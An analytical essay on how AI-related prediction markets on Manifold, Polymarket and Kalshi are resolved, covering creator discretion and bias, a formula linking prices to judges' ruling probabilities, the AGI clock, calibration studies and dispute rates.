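Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* now has the same conditions as the 2030 market, but its earlier ones were stricter. In a copy from 14 July 2025, the description required the AI to work "without any human assistance during the solution process" and allowed people only to set it up and train it. By 7 February 2026, when the price was 50%, the description also allowed them to prompt the model. This makes it easier to argue that the Navier–Stokes proof counts, since somebody presumably told the agents what to prove. However, someone replied in the comments that a human "cannot provide any part of the solution". Like the 2030 market, this one should stay open until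 a journal or Clay has accepted a proof. So should Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, which was at 68% after a small NO bet in a copy from 22 October 2025. A trader there had asked whether a human solution with significant AI help would count.

Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* does not require Clay's recognition, according to its description (copy of 24 May 2025). The Navier–Stokes proof therefore gives the market's creator a strong case for resolving it YES, and someone who held YES has less reason to wait.

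Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* may be the most awkward of these markets. The creator asked for publication in a prestigious journal and had traders bet on who would deserve the credit. On 7 February 2026, "AI Model", which covers an AI that works "(mostly) independently", was at 3%. "Human-AI Collaboration", which covers substantial contributions from both sides, was at 20%, and "No proof" was at 75%. Alpöge's account suggests collaboration. A trader who had paid Ṁ3 for 100 "AI Model" shares would have a reason to disagree, because the shares would pay out Ṁ100 if the creator decided that Claude had done most of the work.

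The "No proof" answer has a separate flaw. Under the description, the resolution is N/A if no verified proof appears by 2028. If the Riemann proof is still awaiting publication at the deadline, holders of "No proof" would therefore win nothing despite being right. Creators can no longer choose N/A, so a moderator would have to apply that resolution.

By contrast, the outcome of Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* is clear. Its creator wrote that the market would automatically resolve NO if another entity published a valid proof first. Anthropic's proof meets that condition, and the market's description does not require publication in a journal. The market had been at 3% on 19 April 2026.

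In two older Manifold markets, the creators differed on what counted as an AI's achievement. One market, which ran until June 2025, required academics to accept the solution and people to credit an AI as the "primary solver", but did not require the Clay Mathematics Institute's approval. Its creator also allowed for a delay if mathematicians disagreed. In the other, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, the creator said a model reciting a human's proof from memory would be enough for YES. Both deadlines passed before the real proofs arrived.

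### Accusations of bias

Most documented complaints about bias concern what a judge might do later. In Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* (copy of 20 September 2024), the creator, Zvi Mowshowitz, promised to follow Leopold Aschenbrenner's verdict if he gave one. A trader asked YES holders how their forecasts would change if Mowshowitz judged the question himself, because Aschenbrenner had "a modest incentive to confirm his own predictions". The deadline was still three years away, and the trader did not allege that Aschenbrenner had given a false verdict.

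Reeves faced stronger objections to betting in his own AGI market. One trader thought no creator should trade in a question this subjective. Another withdrew a small bet because the outcome would need judgment calls. Primer suggested running a trial market until the criteria were ready, cancelling it, and then perhaps asking someone else to host the real one. Reeves refused, partly because he dislikes resolving markets N/A, and argued that people could wait to trade until the definition satisfied them.

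Reeves also defended creators betting in their own markets. He wrote on Manifold that he creates markets mostly to bet in them. He would not mind if Scott Alexander held shares in one of Alexander's own markets, because he thought an honest creator would, if anything, lean against his own position. He thought a creator who trades openly and explains his reasoning is better than one who doesn't trade but writes vague criteria. For his own market, he promised to hear objections and hand the final decision to someone else if needed, but admitted that "ultimately you're still trusting me on what 'if needed' means".

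This defence is reasonable, but Reeves wrote it before Stralor tied RemNi's series to his market. If Reeves has kept his NO bets in that series, his decision about his own small market could now make him a profit in several larger ones. People who trade only in RemNi's markets may never have seen his promise. Accrue's listing *Markets by Daniel Reeves* still showed the baseline market as open in June 2026, with 72 traders.

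No moderator found in any of these disputes that a creator had resolved an AI market early or wrongly for personal gain. Proven bias is rare in the surviving record, which is incomplete. Moderators discuss some cases in private, as Reeves did with RemNi's markets, and creators can hide comments. Many pages survive only in copies made before the market resolved, when most traders would have had nothing to complain about yet. A bad resolution in a market with a dozen traders could also cost them so little that nobody reported it.

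## What the price means when one person decides

A price on Manifold is a forecast of how the market's creator will rule. The more likely that ruling is to match what happens, the more readers can learn about the event from the price.

Let q be the chance that the event happens, a the chance that the market resolves YES if it does, and b the chance that it resolves YES if it doesn't. Leaving aside N/A and the cost of tying up mana for years, the price should be about

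aq + b(1 − q).

With a perfect judge, a is 1, b is 0 and the price is q. In a hypothetical market on whether an AI will make a major scientific discovery next year, suppose the true chance is 30%. The creator is strict about the word "major", so traders expect a YES only 80% of the time if there is such a discovery. If there isn't, they see a 5% chance that hype will persuade the creator to resolve YES anyway. The price is then 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 27.5%, which is close enough to the true chance for most purposes.

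Prices for long shots are harder to interpret. If the event has a 5% chance, a is 0.90 and b is 0.10, the price is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 14%, nearly three times the true chance. Of those 14 percentage points, 9.5 come from the chance that the event never happens and the creator resolves YES anyway. With these values of a and b, the price should not fall below 10%, however unlikely the event is.

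A reader who knew a and b could calculate the event's probability, q = (price − b)/(a − b), but the result is sensitive to b when the price is low. At a price of 14%, with a still at 90%, q is 5% if b is 10% and almost 16% if b is zero.

The formula can also be written as b + (a − b)q. If the event becomes ten points more likely, the price rises by 7.5 points in the first example and by 8 in the second. The price carries information about the event unless a equals b, in which case the creator is just as likely to resolve YES whether or not the event happened. Changes in a price are therefore often easier to interpret than its level, provided no clarification has changed a or b in the meantime.

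All this assumes that the event is defined clearly enough to have a probability. Two people who mean different things by "AGI" should draw different conclusions from the same price.

### The argument over discretion

Critics of vague markets complain that traders end up studying the judge instead of the event. One early Manifold market was about how much of Petrov Day 2022 would pass before someone used a red button to take down the front page of LessWrong, a discussion forum. A bug let unauthorised users press the button, and the page went down within hours before the administrators restored it. A trader who saw the blank page and bet on an early takedown had the facts right, but the market stayed open because that takedown apparently didn't count.

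Jacob Pfau, an AI alignment researcher who has created many Manifold markets, reported in 2024 that two of his three largest positions depended on details the creators had left unclear. He guessed that 66% of AI questions on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than 10%, compared with 33% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where moderators review questions before they open. He wrote that most questions about AI benchmarks do not specify whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. His percentages are guesses, but the gaps he described are easy to see in the markets on AGI and the Millennium Prize Problems.

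Defenders of the system rely partly on reputation to keep creators fair. A creator who resolves unfairly should lose traders, and Manifold added a way for users to rate resolutions. Reputation works best when outsiders can check the answer. A creator's good record on release dates is weak evidence of how they will judge AGI, and they may leave before they have to decide, as RemNi did.

Some users have suggested markets on the creator's ruling, one on whether the creator will rule YES if the event happens and another on whether the creator will rule YES if it doesn't. A reader could use their prices as estimates of a and b in the formula. However, these markets would need a trusted judge other than the creator to decide whether the event had really happened.

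Moderators are a second safeguard. They overturn plainly false resolutions, which brings a closer to 1 and b closer to 0 where the criteria are clear. But they leave defensible readings alone, so they help much less with the kind of market Pfau complained about.

The defenders also argue that many questions would never exist if every creator had to write several pages of rules. Pfau's own proposals would take creators little effort. Users could vote on whether a question was well defined, with the best ones collected in a separate feed, or creators could earn a badge for answering every request for clarification. He thought it would be quite easy to halve the share of ambiguous AI questions but hard to get it down to 5%. On the third question where he held a large position, the creator had filled the gap in the rules after he asked in the comments.

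Resolving a market strictly by its wording can also defeat the purpose of the question. Scott Alexander described a case from Kalshi in an early 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Kalshi had promised to resolve a market on the Oscars' television audience when a major news source published the figures. The *New York Times* published preliminary numbers within minutes, without calling them preliminary, and higher ones the next day. Kalshi resolved the market on the first numbers, so traders who had correctly forecast the final audience lost.

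In the formula, strict rules can bring *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0 for the event defined in the small print, but that event may still differ from the one in the title. The defenders are right that long rules do not remove the problem. But their argument better supports letting people ask vague questions than quoting the resulting prices as probabilities.

### Creators who trade in their own markets

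A creator's own bets can also make traders worry that the market will be resolved wrongly. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and traders think the creator is 95% likely to resolve the market YES if it happens and 5% likely to do so if it doesn't. The price is then 32%. If they then see that the creator has bought a lot of YES, they might raise the 5% to 15%. The price would rise to 39%, although the event is no more likely than before.

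The creator may also have bought YES because of real information. Quinesweeper did so before the statement on extinction risk, while other traders feared a false resolution. Someone who sees only the price and the purchases can't tell which explanation is right.

Critics point out that financial markets would not let a judge bet on the verdict. In one such argument, a creator who held YES replied that Manifold encouraged creators to take part and could easily have forbidden it. The creator had also changed the criteria several times, each time making a YES less likely. That is decent evidence of good faith, though other traders who held YES might not have liked the changes.

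Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, provide a broader test. In October 2026 they downloaded the list of all Manifold markets and reconstructed the trading in nearly 17,000 of them. About 10,800 were "external" markets, on events outside the creator's own life, and creators had traded in about 60% of these. If creators often bent their rulings to suit their bets, their purchases should have landed on the winning side more often than those of strangers in the same market. They landed there 0.9 percentage points less often, with a standard error of 1.0.

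This is good evidence against widespread cheating, but it does not rule out rare cases. The researchers could not link a creator to a second account under another name, and they did not analyse AI markets separately.

In markets on the creator's own future, by contrast, such as whether they would go to the gym three times in a week, the creator's purchases won 4.0 points more often than strangers' did, mostly because of bets near the end. Chen and colleagues could not separate three possible reasons: creators know their own progress, control their own behaviour and decide the resolution. An employee of an AI company who opened a market on its next release might know its progress and decide the resolution, even without controlling the release.

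### The year on Manifold's AGI clock

Manifold's best-known AGI forecast comes from *AGI When?*, a market with several of these problems. It supplies the year for a large clock on the site's AI page. The expected year was 2031 in the copy of 8 April 2025 and 2046 in Manifold's copy of 9 May 2026.

The market is meant to resolve to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test. According to its description, which cites a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor and a question on Metaculus, the criteria "are still in draft form". One trader wondered what "reliably" would mean when judges try to tell the AI from the humans. Another bought shares after a study in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A third replied that the study's five-minute test was certainly not high-quality.

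The criteria also leave it unclear who will test an AI that could pass. Traders knew of no test planned soon, though one expected the organisers of the Kurzweil bet to hold one in 2029. The same trader thought nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a capable AI exists by 2030, and a 50% chance that, if it does, somebody has demonstrated it by then. If Manifold waits for a demonstration, the market's probabilities for the years up to 2030 should total 20%.

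Traders say that the last answer, 2049, also covers every later year, although the description doesn't mention this. Someone who expects AGI in 2070, or never, therefore buys the same answer as someone who expects it in 2049.

The headline year is also a mean, although the aim stated in the description is the community's median. When the page showed 2031, a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Bayesian explained that the site multiplies each year by its probability and adds the results. If traders gave 2028 a 60% chance and the last answer 40%, the median would be 2028, but the headline would be 2036, even though traders gave that year no chance.

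Neither copy of the page explains the change from 2031 to 2046, so it may not reflect a fifteen-year delay in AGI. Because no answer is later than 2049, a mean of 2046 requires a lot of weight on the last one. If the earlier answers averaged 2034, for instance, the last would need 80% of the weight.

That is hard to reconcile with Manifold's other prices. RemNi's market priced AGI before 2029 at 29% in April 2026. If *AGI When?* also had 29% on the years before 2029, its mean could not be later than about 2043, even with all the remaining probability on 2049. Traders may have decided that nobody would ever run the test, or the number may have had a technical cause, such as a change in how the site calculates it. Until somebody finds the reason, the change is not evidence about progress in AI.

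### What the calibration record measures

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. On the April 2025 copy of the page, Manifold wrote that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Chen and colleagues found that external markets whose creators had never opened a market about themselves resolved YES 0.9 percentage points less often than their final prices implied. For markets on the creator's own future, the gap was 4.4 points.

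These figures compare prices with resolutions, since nobody has a separate record of what happened. If 100 markets like the long shot above are all priced at 14% and 14 resolve YES, the prices are perfectly calibrated, even though the event happened in only about five of the markets. A good calibration record therefore shows that traders can predict creators' rulings, but not that the rulings are right.

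The same problem affects the argument on Manifold's *Calibration* page (copy of 7 March 2026) that experts who know better than the market could make a lot of money and correct it. An expert who is sure the true chance is 5% gains nothing by betting against a 14% price if she also thinks there is a 14% chance that the creator will resolve YES.

Final prices also make markets look more accurate than they were earlier, because much of the news is out by the end. Most readers of an AGI market see it years before then. For external markets created since the start of 2025, Chen and colleagues calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between price and outcome. It was 0.062 for final prices and 0.183 for prices a day after opening. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

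The record also leaves out many of the relevant markets. Chen and colleagues studied only yes-or-no markets that had already resolved, which rules out *AGI When?*. They also excluded external questions containing the word "we", which removes all of RemNi's "Will we get AGI" series. About 9% of external markets had been cancelled, had resolved to a percentage or were still unresolved after closing. The gap would have been 4.7 points towards overpricing if all of these had resolved NO, and 4.6 points towards underpricing if all had resolved YES.

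Splitting the record by subjectivity would be difficult. Two research assistants tried to judge from the titles whether outsiders could verify each outcome, and agreed only 55% of the time. Calibration City, an independent tool described by its developer on Manifund, compares Manifold with Kalshi, Metaculus and Polymarket. The developer wanted users to be able to look up a subject such as sports, or markets more than a year from resolution. A similar breakdown for AI would be useful, but it would still measure the accuracy of prices against creators' rulings.

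*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an older essay, reported that Manifold had a bias towards YES and a Brier score of 0.168, worse than Metaculus's 0.111. The two sites host different questions, so the scores alone prove little, but the essay also reported that Metaculus seemed to do better on the same questions.

Researchers who use Manifold's questions to test AI forecasters usually filter them first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends removing the many irrelevant personal questions. For *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024), Hsieh, Fu and Chen removed vague questions and had GPT-4 keep only yes-or-no questions about external events, which left 201. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) began with about 10,000 questions from several sites and kept 392.

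Such filters are sensible, but the accuracy researchers then report for "Manifold" applies only to the markets that pass them. The filters can also miss subjective questions. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) drops cancelled markets and any question with phrases such as "will I" or "my". "Will we get AGI before 2026?" contains none of the listed phrases, but its answer depends heavily on who is judging.

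Professional operators also leave gaps in their rules. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) let an AI trade on Kalshi for 26 days and excluded a market on the top AI model of the month. The market's rule named a version of Claude and an exact time on 30 April, but didn't say which ranking would decide the result. Since public rankings can disagree, the outcome depended on which one Kalshi chose. Later versions of the contract name LM Arena. One of the researchers works at Kalshi's research arm, so hostility to Kalshi is unlikely to explain the criticism.

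### Outside judges and their disputes

On Polymarket, a large real-money exchange, the person who wrote the question doesn't decide the outcome. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, and the proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. The rate depended a lot on where the answer came from:

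| Source of the answer | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry source | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure is based on only 18 disputes. Still, disputes were generally more common when somebody had to interpret events than when a source reported a number.

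Mahrous and Di Pietro also found mixed evidence about long rules. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty. They were 3.8 times as high in markets with any clause about unusual cases, probably because people write such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with these clauses, those that covered unusual cases more thoroughly had fewer disputes.

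The best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading at more than $200 million. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, but he wore no tie and the outfit wasn't a traditional matching set. Traders challenged both YES and NO, and the UMA holders finally chose NO. Some of the losers alleged that a few large holders controlled the vote, but UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. A menswear writer quoted by Astral Codex Ten thought the outfit was technically a suit but that most people wouldn't call it one. A different judge couldn't have settled which of those meanings the traders had bet on.

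An outside vote doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. Alexander also described a market on a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine, in which a group of YES holders pushed for a YES vote while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee objected with two minutes left, too late to change the result, and the company then switched its recommendation to YES. He considered this the one real breakdown among the disputes he reviewed, and argued that the overall rate matters more than sensational examples.

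That rate is unknown for Manifold. Chen and colleagues left disputes and moderators' corrections to later research. Polymarket's 0.31% is a poor substitute because more than 40% of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample were bets on cryptocurrency prices over fifteen-minute periods, which have little in common with a question about AGI. The two researchers also warned that their analysis covers only one platform.

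Polymarket also has a formal challenge process that leaves a record, and traders on the losing side have a reason to use it because real money is at stake. On Manifold, an unhappy trader can only write a comment or ask a moderator for help, and may not bother over Ṁ40.
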